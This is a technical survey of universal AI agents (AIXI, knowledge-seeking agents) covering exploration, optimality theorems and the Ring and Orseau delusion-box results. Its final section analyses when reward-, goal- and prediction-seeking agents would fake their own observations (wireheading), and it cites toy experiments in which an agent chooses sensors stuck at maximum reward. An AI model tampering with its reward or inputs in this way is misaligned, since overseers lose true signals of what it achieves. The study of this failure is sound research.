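# Universal knowledge-seeking agents and how they behave when they can modify themselves

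## Universal agents before 2011, and why AIXI stops exploring

A universal knowledge-seeking agent is a mathematical model of an agent whose only goal is to learn which environment it is in. "Universal" means that the model assumes almost nothing about the environment except that some computable rule governs it. No computer could run such an agent. The computer scientist Laurent Orseau defined the first one in 2011, and over the next few years he, Mark Ring, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter worked out how these agents behave. They mainly asked what an agent would do if all it wanted was to find out how its world works, and whether it would cheat, for instance by feeding itself made-up data.

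Cheating was a concern because Ring and Orseau had shown in 2011 that some kinds of advanced agents maximize their rewards by taking direct control of their inputs, as Muehlhauser (2013) recalls in the interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed an agent that ignores reward and tries to explore its whole world optimally. He placed it halfway between two older ideal models: Solomonoff induction, which only predicts, and AIXI, which acts to earn reward. This section describes both models, then a defect that Orseau found in AIXI in 2010.

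### Agent, environment, history

At each time step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation. For a reward-seeking agent, the observation comes with a reward, a number between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions and observations so far. A policy maps every possible history to the next action (or to probabilities over actions), and an environment maps every history and action to probabilities over the next observation. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives the example of a robot whose actions drive motors and send data packets, whose observations come from cameras and other sensors, and whose reward comes from a human supervisor or a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

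Most work on reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, assumes that the next observation depends only on the latest observation and action. The theory of universal agents drops that assumption. The next observation may depend on the whole history, the agent may see only part of the environment's state, and the environment may contain traps, which are states the agent cannot leave and where its actions make no difference.

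The standard model still makes the simplifying assumption that the agent is outside the environment and affects it only through its actions. Leike points out that this is accurate for a chess program but often false for an agent in the real world, which is part of the environment that computes it. An agent in the standard model therefore cannot alter its own code, so researchers had to change the model before they could study self-modification.

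The environments considered are the computable ones, meaning those that a program can simulate. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) justify this choice in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* by the strong Church–Turing thesis, the hypothesis that the physical universe is computable, perhaps with the help of random noise. If the hypothesis is right, the class includes every environment an agent could meet.

### The universal prior and the mixture

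The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior: a positive weight w(ν) for every environment ν in the class. The universal prior sets the weight by simplicity. If K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, the weight is proportional to 2^(−K(ν)), so each extra bit of program halves it. The agent then learns by Bayes' rule. Write ν(h) for the probability that environment ν gives to the observations in history h, given the actions in h. The mixture is the weighted average

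ξ(h) = Σ w(ν) · ν(h), summed over all environments ν,

and the posterior, the weight of ν after the agent has seen h, is

w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / ξ(h).

In a toy case with three environments, the agent faces two levers, left and right. Suppose the shortest programs for the three environments take 2, 3 and 3 bits. The raw weights are then 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 when scaled to add up to one.

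| Environment | Prior weight | Left lever pays | Right lever pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dud | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Prize | 1/4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Trap | 1/4 | 0.5, until the first pull of the right lever | 0, and after that both levers pay 0 for ever |

Before any pull, the mixture gives a probability of 1/4 that the right lever pays 1 and 3/4 that it pays 0. Suppose the agent pulls it and receives 0. The prize environment gave that outcome probability zero, so its weight drops to zero, and the other two weights rescale to 2/3 for the dud and 1/3 for the trap. If the agent then pulls left and receives 0.5, the trap's weight also drops to zero and the dud has all the weight. In noisy environments, an unlikely observation lowers an environment's weight without bringing it to zero.

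Ray Solomonoff used such a mixture in the 1960s for pure prediction, where the predictor watches a sequence and cannot influence it. The guarantees there are very strong. Leike notes that for a deterministic binary sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it.

### AIXI

Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 by adding actions to Solomonoff's scheme. *AIXIjs*, a browser demonstration of AIXI and its relatives, introduces such models with the informal question of what would count as rational behaviour if one assumed very little about the environment and had unlimited computation. After every history, AIXI takes the action that maximizes expected future reward under the mixture.

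"Future reward" needs a horizon, a rule for how far ahead the agent counts and with what weights. A discount function gives each step k a weight γₖ, and the weights from step t onwards add up to a finite total Γₜ. The value of a policy π in an environment ν after a history h is

V(π, ν, h) = (1/Γₜ) · E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + …],

where rₖ is the reward at step k and E is the expectation when π acts in ν. Dividing by Γₜ keeps every value between 0 and 1. The common choice is geometric discounting, γₖ = γ^k for a fixed γ below 1, and with it the agent's foresight has a constant length: at γ = 0.9 the next 44 steps carry 99% of the weight, at γ = 0.99 the next 459 do. Other discount functions give a horizon that grows with age. With γₖ = 1/(k(k+1)), an agent at step t puts half its weight on the next t steps, so it always looks about as far ahead as it has already lived.

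A policy's value under the mixture is the average of its values in the individual environments, weighted by the posterior. Always pulling the left lever is worth 0.5 in all three environments. Pulling the right lever once, then doing whatever is best given the result, is worth 1 in the prize environment, 0 in the trap, and 0.5γ in the dud, where the agent misses one reward and goes back to the left lever. The weighted average is 0.25 + 0.25γ, which is 0.475 at γ = 0.9 and below 0.5 for every γ below 1. So AIXI with this prior pulls left, however patient it is. Pulling left teaches it nothing, because the left lever gives the same reward in all three environments, so it makes the same choice at every later step. If it is in the prize environment, it gets half the reward it could have had.

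### On-policy and off-policy learning

The agent at the levers has made no wrong predictions, since it expected 0.5 from the left lever and received 0.5 each time. The theory distinguishes on-policy learning, which is learning to predict what follows from the actions one takes, from off-policy learning, which is learning to predict what would follow from the actions one does not take.

Leike proves that if the true environment has positive prior weight, the mixture's estimate of the value of the policy that a Bayesian agent follows converges to the true value with probability 1. This on-policy convergence holds because the mixture gives every history at least w(μ) times the probability that the true environment μ gives it. The mixture's total surprise over all time, measured in bits, therefore exceeds that of a predictor who knows μ by at most log₂(1/w(μ)). For the prize environment above,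 which has weight 1/4, that is two bits.

No comparable result holds off-policy. The agent at the levers gives the prize a weight of 1/4 at the start and still does after a million pulls, because nothing it observes bears on the prize. This cannot happen in Solomonoff's setting, where the same data arrive whatever the predictor does. Hutter acknowledges in his overview *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that no active agent can satisfy bounds like those for passive prediction, so one has to settle for weaker ones. For example, consider two environments in which the first action fixes the reward at either 1 or 0 for ever, and the good action in one is the bad action in the other. No policy can be sure of doing well in both.

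Knowledge-seeking agents address this gap. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) prove that their agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take.

### What an optimal agent could be

Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike shows that this means little, because every policy is Pareto optimal when the class includes all computable environments. For any two policies that choose different actions after some history, there is a computable environment that reproduces the history and then gives one policy reward 1 forever and the other 0, so neither can dominate. Of the eight notions of optimality he examines, only one is both objective and nontrivial, namely that the agent should do as well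 as possible in the long run.

Lattimore and Hutter give two versions. Let V* be the best value that any policy can reach from the current history in the true environment, and V the value of the agent's own policy from there. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if V* − V goes to zero as time passes, in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of V* − V over all steps so far goes to zero. A weakly optimal agent may go on making serious mistakes for ever, provided that they take up a vanishing share of its time. (For agents or environments with randomness, the convergence has to hold with probability 1.)

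Lattimore and Hutter themselves point out an odd feature of both definitions. The agent only has to match the best value available from its current position, so an agent that enters an inescapable state with reward 0 forever counts as optimal, since no policy could do better from there.

### Orseau's result of 2010

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. In 2010 Orseau proved that neither AIXI nor any other Bayesian agent with a static prior has this property, so choosing a better prior does not help. A static prior is one that the designer fixes at the start and that only Bayes' rule updates afterwards. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key idea of the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. The lever world without the trap illustrates this for an agent that uses geometric discounting and now gives weight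 to every computable environment.

1. Put AIXI in the dud environment, where the left lever pays 0.5 and the right lever pays 0. If it keeps pulling the right lever a sizeable share of the time, it is already failing there. So suppose that it pulls it more and more rarely.
2. Each pull of the right lever that pays 0 eliminates the environments that predicted a payment at that step. Others survive, such as "like the dud until step 1,000, and from then on the right lever pays 1". There is one such late-prize environment for every step number, so no finite number of tests eliminates them all. But their weights have a finite sum, and the part belonging to prizes that are still to come shrinks towards zero as the tests go on.
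3. A test costs one payment of 0.5. Leaving aside the worth of later tests, the sum is the same as before: a test pays only if the probability that the right lever now pays 1 is above (1 − γ)/(2 − γ). At γ = 0.9 that is 1 in 11, and at γ = 0.99 it is 1 in 101. Patience lowers the bar but does not remove it.
4. At some point the combined weight of all the late-prize environments falls below the bar. AIXI stops testing. From then on it sees only the left lever paying 0.5, which fits the dud and the late-prize environments equally well, so their combined weight stays where it is and AIXI never tests again.
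5. Let T be the step of the last test, and consider the environment that behaves like the dud up to T and pays 1 for the right lever afterwards. It is computable, and the prior gave it positive weight from the beginning. Every observation that AIXI receives in it is the same as in the dud, so every action is the same too. AIXI earns 0.5 for ever where 1 was available, and the average shortfall tends to 0.5.

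The full class includes stranger environments than those with late prizes, such as ones that give reward only after a long, exact sequence of actions, and a proof has to handle these too. It follows the same pattern of finding an environment in which AIXI gives up some action, then changing the part of that environment AIXI no longer explores.

Whether this is a fault in AIXI is debatable. Orseau's journal version of the result, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), adds that the suboptimal behaviour is "still the most rational one". There is a good case for this, because under AIXI's own weights, each further test lowers expected reward, and an agent that tests anyway does worse in most of the environments it thinks likely. But somebody chose those weights before there was any evidence, and AIXI then avoids the evidence that could correct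 them.

Leike shows how bad this can get with the dogmatic prior, which he and Hutter had published in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). The construction starts with any computable policy, however silly, and a small number ε, say 0.01. For every environment, it adds a twin that behaves identically as long as the agent follows the policy and gives reward 0 forever after the first deviation. The twin gets 99% of the original's weight, and the original keeps 1%. Observations made while following the policy cannot distinguish the two, so the odds stay at 99 to 1 however long the agent follows it. Under this prior, AIXI keeps to the policy as long as it expects a value above 0.01 from it. The prior is still universal, since every computable environment has positive weight. A universal prior need not be this perverse, but the example makes it hard to argue that AIXI's choices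 are rational independently of the prior. This is now a standard caveat. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats it when introducing AIXI and mentions Thompson sampling, which draws one environment at random from the posterior and acts optimally for it for a while, as a possible remedy.

### Forcing the agent to explore

Lattimore and Hutter asked whether any agent could meet the standard that AIXI misses. For the weak version, the answer depends on the horizon. With geometric discounting, they constructed an agent that succeeds in all deterministic computable environments. Most of the time it acts optimally for the first environment on a fixed list that is consistent with its history, but at step n, with probability 1/n, it starts a burst of about log n random actions. These probabilities sum to infinity, so there are infinitely many bursts, but the share of time they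 take up goes to zero. Since the horizon is constant, the bursts eventually grow longer than it. Each then has a small fixed chance of trying exactly the actions that would expose a mistake, so one of them eventually will. For the discount function 1/(k(k+1)), they proved that no policy succeeds, computable or not. The agent would repeatedly have to explore for about as long as it has already lived, so the share of its time spent exploring could not go to zero.

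They also prove that no deterministic computable policy is even weakly optimal, because an environment can simulate the policy and reward only the other action, and that no policy is strongly optimal under a computable discount function. The second proof uses the same trick as Orseau's. Strong optimality forces the agent to stop exploring for long stretches, and the environment can then change without the agent noticing.

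Eight years later Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent In General Environments*, presented an agent that is strongly optimal with probability 1 in all computable environments, including noisy ones, if its horizon is bounded. This seems compatible with Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility proof because the new agent is randomized. The proof treats a policy as a fixed function from histories to actions, so the counterexample can be built around the step after which the agent's long explorations end. A randomized agent has no such step, and its chance of exploring can shrink to zero while it still explores infinitely often.

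### Earlier agents with a taste for information

All of these repairs add exploration to an agent that wants reward. The alternative, making information itself the reward, is older than AIXI. In 1995, Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber described a reinforcement learner that estimates how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and whose reward is the amount by which a new experience changes those estimates. The learner stops getting reward from a part of its world once its estimates there settle, even if the outcomes stay random. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011) gave the idea a Bayesian form, measuring how far an observation shifts the agent's beliefs, and showed how to plan for the total expected shift over many steps rather than only the next one. The algorithms in both papers work for small worlds with a finite number of states, which the agent can observe and return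 to. Orseau's 2011 agent may face any computable environment, with no guarantee that it can visit a state twice.

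## The first knowledge-seeking agents (2011 to 2014)

Orseau presented his agent at a learning theory conference in 2011 and published a journal version under the same title in 2014. The agent assumes a deterministic world, where the same history and the same action always lead to the same observation. An environment is then a program that reads actions and prints observations, and the agent learns by ruling out programs that don't reproduce the whole history.

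### Utility as the weight left on the list

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), give the definition in a compact form. Let ρ(h) be the total prior weight of the programs that are still consistent with history h. It starts at 1 and can only fall, because no observation puts a program back on the list. The agent's utility is

u(h) = −ρ(h),

so the agent prefers histories that few programs, or only improbable ones, can reproduce. The best possible score belongs to a history that leaves only the true program and any others that behave exactly like it.

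The rest of the agent is the same as in AIXI. Ring and Orseau describe every universal agent by a prior ρ, a utility function u and a horizon function w(t, k), which is the weight that an agent at step t puts on utility at step k. The agent takes the action a with the highest value v(ha), where

v(ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao), summed over all observations o,

v(h) = w(t, |h|) · u(h) + max v(ha), with the maximum over all actions a,

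and |h| is the length of the history. For a reward-seeker, u is the latest reward and w is 1 for each of the next m steps. For the knowledge-seeker, w is 1 only when k is exactly t + m. A reward-seeker has to add up its rewards step by step. The knowledge-seeker has no need to, since ρ(h) already reflects everything that the agent has learned since the beginning, and a single reading at one future step is enough.

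The prior supplies both the predictions ρ(o | ha) and the utility. In a class of deterministic environments, an observation with probability p leaves exactly a fraction p of the current weight. An agent that starts with the full list of environments and looks one step ahead therefore expects a utility of −Σp², where the sum runs over the possible observations. The square in this formula is why the agent is usually called Square-KSA (KSA stands for knowledge-seeking agent).

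Suppose the list holds eight equally likely programs and the agent can choose among three actions.

| Programs that predict each observation | Expected utility, −Σp² | Entropy in bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 and 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 7 and 1 | −(49 + 1)/64 ≈ −0.78 | 0.54 |
| 4 and 4 | −(16 + 16)/64 = −0.5 | 1 |

All eight programs predict the same result for the first action, so the agent would learn nothing from it. The second action could identify the true program immediately, but seven times out of eight it would remove only one candidate. The third always removes four, so the agent takes it.

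With a longer horizon, the agent plans whole sequences of actions. Two even splits in a row leave two programs, for a utility of −0.25. Suppose an 8/0 action, which rules out no programs, opens a door, and each of the eight programs predicts something different behind it. An agent that plans two steps ahead will open the door and then look, because that leaves one program and a utility of −0.125.

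### The logarithmic form

The last column of the table is for a second version of the agent, Shannon-KSA, whose utility is −log₂ ρ(h). Its expected utility one step ahead is Σ p · log₂(1/p), the Shannon entropy of the next observation, which measures in bits how uncertain the agent is about what it will see. Leike takes this version from the 2014 article and writes its value for a general horizon as the expected −log₂ of the probability the mixture gives to all observations up to step m. The name "entropy-seeking agent" covers both versions.

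The two rank the three actions above in the same order, but they can disagree. Take 64 equally likely programs and two possible experiments.

- The even experiment has two outcomes, and each leaves 32 programs. The sum of squares is 0.5 and the entropy is 1 bit.
- The long-shot experiment has one outcome that leaves 48 programs, with probability 3/4, and sixteen outcomes that each leave a single program, with probability 1/64 each. The sum of squares is about 0.57 and the entropy is about 1.81 bits.

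Square-KSA runs the even experiment because it minimizes the expected number of programs left, which is 32 for the even experiment and 36.25 for the long shot. Shannon-KSA runs the long shot because it maximizes the expected number of times the list is halved. The long shot halves the list six times when it succeeds, which outweighs the three cases in four in which it removes only a quarter of the programs.

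It is hard to say that either −ρ(h) or −log₂ ρ(h) is the right utility function. The logarithm has one clear advantage. The entropy of two successive observations is the entropy of the first plus the expected entropy of the second given the first, and squares have no such rule. But −ρ(h) always lies between −1 and 0, whereas −log₂ ρ(h) has no upper limit, and Leike notes that over an infinite horizon the logarithmic value may not converge without discounting.

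Leike also gives an example where Shannon-KSA picks the wrong action in a world without noise. A program can run forever without printing anything, so the probabilities in a mixture over all programs may sum to less than 1. In his example, two environments are equally likely. One action makes the first environment print 0 and the second print 1, each with probability 0.1; otherwise the environment prints nothing and the interaction ends. Another action makes both print 0 with probability 0.5. Only the first action can tell the environments apart, but its value is 2 × 0.05 × log₂ 20 ≈ 0.43, while the useless action's value is 0.5 × log₂ 2 = 0.5, so the agent chooses the useless one.

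Square-KSA has the opposite problem if the missing probability counts as zero. Its utilities are all negative, so it favors actions that are likely to produce no output. An action after which both environments print 0 with probability 0.1 and otherwise end would have value −0.01, compared with −0.5 for an action that is certain to reveal which environment is the true one. Rescaling the mixture so that its probabilities sum to 1 fixes both problems, and Leike assumes this rescaling in the rest of his treatment.

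### Why exploring costs this agent nothing

In the lever world of the previous section, AIXI pulled the left lever for ever because testing the right one meant giving up reward. The left lever pays 0.5 in all three environments, so its value for Square-KSA is −1. The right lever pays 1 in the prize environment (weight 1/4) and 0 in the other two (3/4 together), so its value is −(1/16 + 9/16) ≈ −0.63, and the agent pulls it first. If it pays 0, one pull of the left lever distinguishes the dud from the trap, so the agent knows which environment it is in after at most two steps. The prize itself doesn't attract the agent, so once it has seen the right lever pay 1, it has no reason to pull that lever again.

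As Orseau put it to Muehlhauser, for such an agent "exploration is exploitation". A reward-seeker has to decide how much reward to give up for information that may lead to more reward later. A knowledge-seeker can only give up one piece of information for another, so it only has to decide the order in which to gather them.

The order of actions matters when the world contains traps. Suppose the lever world also has a lamp that is red in half of the environments and green in the other half. The agent sees the colour when it presses a button, but springing the trap cuts the power permanently. An agent that looks three steps ahead can press the button, then pull the right lever, then the left, and learn everything, with an expected utility of about −0.19. If it pulls the right lever before pressing the button, it may never see the colour, and its best expected utility is about −0.22. So it presses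 the button first.

Orseau also said in the interview that if knowledge-seeking meant learning to predict all possible futures, the agent might jump into a trap on purpose, since a place where nothing ever changes is perfectly predictable. The knowledge-seeking agent places no value on being trapped, because its utility depends on the programs it has ruled out, and in a trap it rules out no more. But it does value finding out whether something is a trap, and in a small world it will eventually test this.

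Ring and Orseau call the agent in many ways the opposite of one that tries to predict its inputs correctly, since it learns most when an observation violates its expectations. They also say that under the universal prior it tries to maximize the Kolmogorov complexity of what it knows about the environment, the shortest-program length K from the previous section. Since short programs hold most of the weight, the agent has to reach a history that no short program reproduces to reduce that weight.

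### An agent without a teacher

AIXI depends on a person or device to define its rewards. Orseau calls this the "teacher" and argues that AIXI as it stands is not fully autonomous because it needs one. The knowledge-seeker computes its utility from its own history and prior, so it has no reward channel and nobody has to decide what to reward.

The designer still has to choose a horizon and a prior, and the prior determines what counts as a large discovery, so two agents with different priors can score the same event differently. Ruling out programs also has little to do with understanding in the ordinary sense. A wall inscribed with 1,000 arbitrary binary digits is worth about 1,000 bits to Shannon-KSA, while a physical law that takes 200 bits to write down is worth at most about 200, however much it explains. The agent would eventually seek both, but if it had a short horizon and time for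 only one, it might well read the wall rather than learn the law.

Orseau seems to have seen a weakness of this kind. He told Muehlhauser that he expected the agent's 2013 successor to behave better even in deterministic environments, because it would not stay with one source of information for too long and so would not be a "monomaniac". This is consistent with Leike's remark that seeking entropy and seeking information coincide when every environment in the class is deterministic. The successor's class also includes noisy environments, so the agent soon treats a long string of arbitrary digits as the output of a fair coin, which is a very simple hypothesis, and stops seeking more of them.

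### The convergence theorem

Ring and Orseau expect their learning agents to converge to optimal behaviour but do not prove it. Orseau proves it in another paper from the same year, which shows strong asymptotic optimality for a class of horizon functions.

Optimality here refers to the agent's own utility, not to reward. Ring and Orseau define the standard through an informed twin of the agent, which knows the true environment and uses it to predict the results of its actions, but scores histories with the same −ρ(h) as the learner. The twin is odd because it already knows the environment and still tries to produce a history that would convince an agent that started with the prior ρ.

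In the example with eight programs, the true program might be the one that stands alone in the 7/1 split. The informed twin would then take that action, knowing that it will leave one program, and score −0.125. The learner cannot tell which program is true, so it would take the even split and score −0.5. Its shortfall of 0.375 comes from this missing information. Strong asymptotic optimality means that such shortfalls go to zero as the history grows, and in this example they reach zero after three even splits.

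A simplified argument, which is not Orseau's proof, shows why one should expect this. Suppose the agent scores every step k by −ρ(h), weighted by a discount function as in AIXI, so that the weight on a given future step does not change as the agent gets closer to it. Let c be the prior weight of the true program.

1. Along the actual history, ρ(h) never rises and never drops below c. Write r for the amount by which it is still going to fall. Since the total fall is at most 1 − c, r goes to zero.
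2. The programs that the agent's future experience will eliminate have total weight r. All the others agree with the true program about everything the agent is going to see. So the agent, averaging over the programs on its list, expects its own plan to lower ρ(h) by at most 2r.
3. Suppose that some other plan would really lower ρ(h) by ε. The true program always keeps a posterior weight of at least c, and no plan can raise ρ(h), so the agent expects a fall of at least cε from that plan.
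4. The agent has chosen the plan with the largest expected fall, so cε is at most 2r. Hence ε is at most 2r/c, and it goes to zero too. In the end, no plan could teach the agent much more than the plan it follows.

AIXI fails at the third step because it runs a test only if it expects to gain more reward from the test than it gives up. The knowledge-seeker values information instead of reward, so when it has little left to learn elsewhere, even a tiny chance that the right lever has changed is enough for it to try that lever again.

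The same argument applies to the dogmatic prior, which gives odds of 99 to 1 that any deviation leads to reward 0 for ever. Deviating would show whether this is true, and would provide about 0.08 bits of information in expectation. A knowledge-seeking agent may delay while it has better things to learn, but by this argument it will eventually deviate, even though it believes that doing so will probably leave it with nothing more to discover.

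The agent ends up with off-policy knowledge. The programs left on its list may still disagree with the true one about the results of actions it never took, but the combined weight of those that disagree within its horizon goes to zero. This is consistent with Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility proof, which concerns reward, because a knowledge-seeker loses nothing by its own standard when it explores.

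### How much the theorem promises

As with the reward version, an agent that has fallen into a trap counts as optimal, because an agent that knew the true environment could not do better there. The argument also gives no useful limit on how long learning takes. An environment with weight 2^(−1000) can surprise the agent by at most 1,000 bits in total, but those bits may arrive over any length of time.

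A moving horizon can also keep an agent from learning. Ring and Orseau's agent reads its utility at step t + m, a target that moves forward as the agent does. Suppose a machine prints one more hard-to-predict digit on a sealed tape at every step. The agent may open the tape once, after which the machine stops and nothing further happens. More digits rule out more programs, so the best plan is to open the tape at the last step that still counts. That step moves back by one each time the agent waits, so the agent never opens the tape. The informed twin waits for the same reason, so the learner is optimal by their shared standard even though it has learned nothing. A discount function like the one in the argument above avoids this problem, because an agent that puts almost no weight on the distant future will not wait forever for a few more digits.

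The theorem does not cover noisy worlds, because its argument needs the floor c, the weight of a program that reproduces the whole history however long it gets. If the world contains a fair coin, no program does that. Each flip halves the weight on the list, so ρ(h) sinks towards zero and the coin yields one bit per flip for ever. The agent can become addicted to this, as Orseau acknowledged to Muehlhauser, and Orseau et al. replaced the utility function in 2013 to fix the problem.

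## The delusion box: which agents fake their own inputs (2011 to 2012)

A fair coin gives a knowledge-seeking agent worthless observations from outside. Ring and Orseau studied a more direct problem, in which the agent writes its own observations. Designers already see a mild form of this in practice: a robot rewarded for moving forward without hitting anything soon learns to drive in circles. An agent that understands its own sensors can take a much shorter route and feed itself whatever input scores best. This is usually called wireheading, after a 1954 experiment by Olds and Milner in which rats neglected to eat because they could press a bar that sent current into the reward centre of their brains.

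### An environment with a box in it

Ring and Orseau divide the environment into an inner environment, which is the world proper, and a delusion box, which sits between that world and the agent. At each step the inner environment produces an observation oᵉ, the box runs a program d on it, and the agent receives

o = d(oᵉ).

Each of the agent's actions has two components, a program d for the delusion box and an ordinary action for the inner environment. Initially, d is the identity function, which passes every observation through unchanged. The inner environment does not receive d, so the agent's choice of program does not affect it.

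The agent doesn't know in advance that its actions have two components, so it has to discover the box through experience, like any other regularity. Let P(DB) be the posterior weight of all environments that contain a box. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to make P(DB) as high as their arguments need. This assumption can fail for a reward-seeker such as AIXI, which may stop exploring before it tries the program that would reveal the box.

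They compare four agents, which share a prior and the formula for choosing actions from the previous section.

| Agent | Utility | Weight that the agent at step t puts on step k |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | 1 for each of the next m steps |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | 2^(t−k), so it halves with every step |
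| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the latest observation correctly, otherwise 0 | 1 for each of the next m steps |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the weight of the environments still consistent with the history | 1 for step t + m only |

The goal-seeker can reach its goal at most once. AIXI is the reward-seeker with the universal prior.

### Reward, goals and predictions

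Statement 1 is that the reward-seeking agent will use the box. Write r̄ for the average reward per step that it expects if it leaves the box alone. If it programs the box to print a reward of 1 at every step, it expects at least P(DB) per step, because the trick works whenever there is a box. If it leaves the box alone, it expects at most

P(DB) · r̄ + (1 − P(DB)) · 1.

The final 1 is a concession that grants the honest agent full reward in every world without a box. Even so, the box is worth more as soon as

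P(DB) > 1/(2 − r̄).

The threshold is 2/3 when r̄ = 0.5 and about 0.91 when r̄ = 0.9. An agent that is doing well needs more certainty before it switches, but the threshold is below 1 whenever r̄ is, so an agent that becomes sure enough that the box exists will use it. Because of the concession, it may switch earlier. For example, an agent that expects a reward of 0.5 per step from honest work, whether or not its world contains a box, switches at P(DB) = 1/2.

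Ring and Orseau add that the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful, offers no protection against the delusion box, because the box is useful by the agent's own utility function.

Small programs behave as the argument predicts. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, built a toy world with 20 states. Each state combined one of five situations with one of four sensor settings: honest, sign reversed, stuck at −3 and stuck at 3, where 3 was the highest possible reward. Their reward agent always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The agent could pick any state directly and knew what each would report, so the test confirms what the definition implies and leaves out the discovery of the box. (*AIXIjs*, the browser demonstration, offers its agents a similar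 temptation, a tile that replaces every reward with about 10^16.)

Statement 2 is that the goal-seeking agent will use the box too. Suppose its goal is that its camera shows a bridge across the river. Building the bridge takes ten steps, and faking convincing footage takes three. The goal-seeker's weights halve with every step, so finishing seven steps sooner makes the goal worth 2^7 = 128 times as much. The agent therefore accepts even a small chance that the trick works, and it uses the box once

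P(DB) > 2^(length of the shortest faked observation string − length of the real plan),

which is 2^(3−10), or 1/128, in this case. If the honest plan were as short as the fake, the threshold would be 1 and the agent would have no reason to cheat. All of this depends on Ring and Orseau's decision to define the goal by observations only. The agent's utility function registers footage of a bridge, and no bridge has to exist.

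The prediction-seeker (Statement 3) tries to predict its next input correctly. An ideal predictor makes about −log₂ ρ(q) errors before it has learned environment q, because each error eliminates at least half the weight of the environments it hasn't yet ruled out. If the true environment has a prior weight of 2^(−1000), that means around 1,000 errors. But the environments that contain a box have more weight together than any one of them has alone. If their combined weight is 2^(−20), then after about 20 errors they hold more than half of the remaining weight, and the agent concludes that it probably has a box. It then programs the box to print something predictable, such as an endless row of zeros, and avoids the other 980 errors.

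The reward-seeker loses less by cheating than the other two agents. It only has to overwrite the reward part of its observation, so it can still see the world and reason about it. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace the observation itself, which blinds them. Ring and Orseau think this blindness is closer to what drugs do to people. But Bill Hibbard points out in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013) that the box is an exact counterpart of the rats' bar only for the reward-seeker, since the others have no reward signal to tamper with. He still regards the box as the natural way to extend the idea to the other agents.

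### Why self-written input teaches nothing

Statement 4 is that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent "will not consistently use the delusion box". Ring and Orseau's argument reverses the one for the predictor. The program that the agent sends to the box is part of its action, so every environment with a box predicts the output correctly. Input that the agent wrote itself therefore cannot rule out any of these environments, and ρ(h) cannot fall below their combined weight. The true environment is only one of them, so the agent has to observe the inner world to lower ρ(h) further.

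Suppose the list holds sixteen equally likely environments, eight with a box and eight without. Within each group, the environments differ in three binary digits, which the agent can read one at a time. The agent sends the program "print 7" to the box. In an environment without a box, no 7 ever appears. Seeing a 7 therefore rules out the eight environments without a box and raises the agent's utility from −1 to −1/2. A second 7 leaves the utility unchanged, because all eight remaining environments predicted it. If the agent reads the three digits instead of requesting a second 7, its utility rises to −1/16.

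So a knowledge-seeker has a good reason to try the box, which is to find out whether it has one. The word "consistently" in Statement 4 allows for this. The agent can also observe the world during the test by programming the box to add 5 to whatever digit comes through. If it then sees a 5 or a 6, it learns both the original digit and that the box exists.

There is also a more general reason why faking doesn't help the agent, and it applies to programs that alter the real observation as well as those that overwrite it. A program d can merge two observations into one, but it cannot separate observations that were the same when they reached the box. The agent's expected utility one step ahead is −Σp², so merging two observations with probabilities p and q lowers it by replacing p² + q² with the larger (p + q)². With four equally likely observations, the expected utility is −0.25. A program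 that merges them into two pairs lowers it to −0.5, and one that always prints the same thing lowers it to −1. The same holds for longer plans, because an agent that sees the real observations can work out what d would have printed and still follow any plan that relied on d. Everitt and Hutter refer to the general form of this fact, the data processing inequality of information theory, by which altering a signal can never make it more informative.

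The inequality allows ties. If d scrambles the observations in a way the agent can undo, no information is lost, and the agent has no preference between scrambled and clear observations. It might then use the box all the time, but this would be harmless because it would still learn about the world just as fast.

### Weak points in Statement 4

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments" and reserve "theorem" and "proof" for more rigorous work. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, also says that the arguments for the other three agents are written formally but are not complete proofs. Those three arguments are still easy to believe because each includes an inequality or an error count. Statement 4 depends more on unstated conditions.

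The argument is about the informed twin from the previous section, and Ring and Orseau only expect the learner to behave similarly. Orseau's convergence theorem gives this some support. For the horizon functions it covers, a learner cannot stay in the box forever while much remains to be learned outside, though it may take any length of time to come out. The argument about merged observations works better for learners because it uses only the agent's own probabilities. It applies to any learner that is already sure it has a box. A learner that is not sure can gain only information about the box itself by using it.

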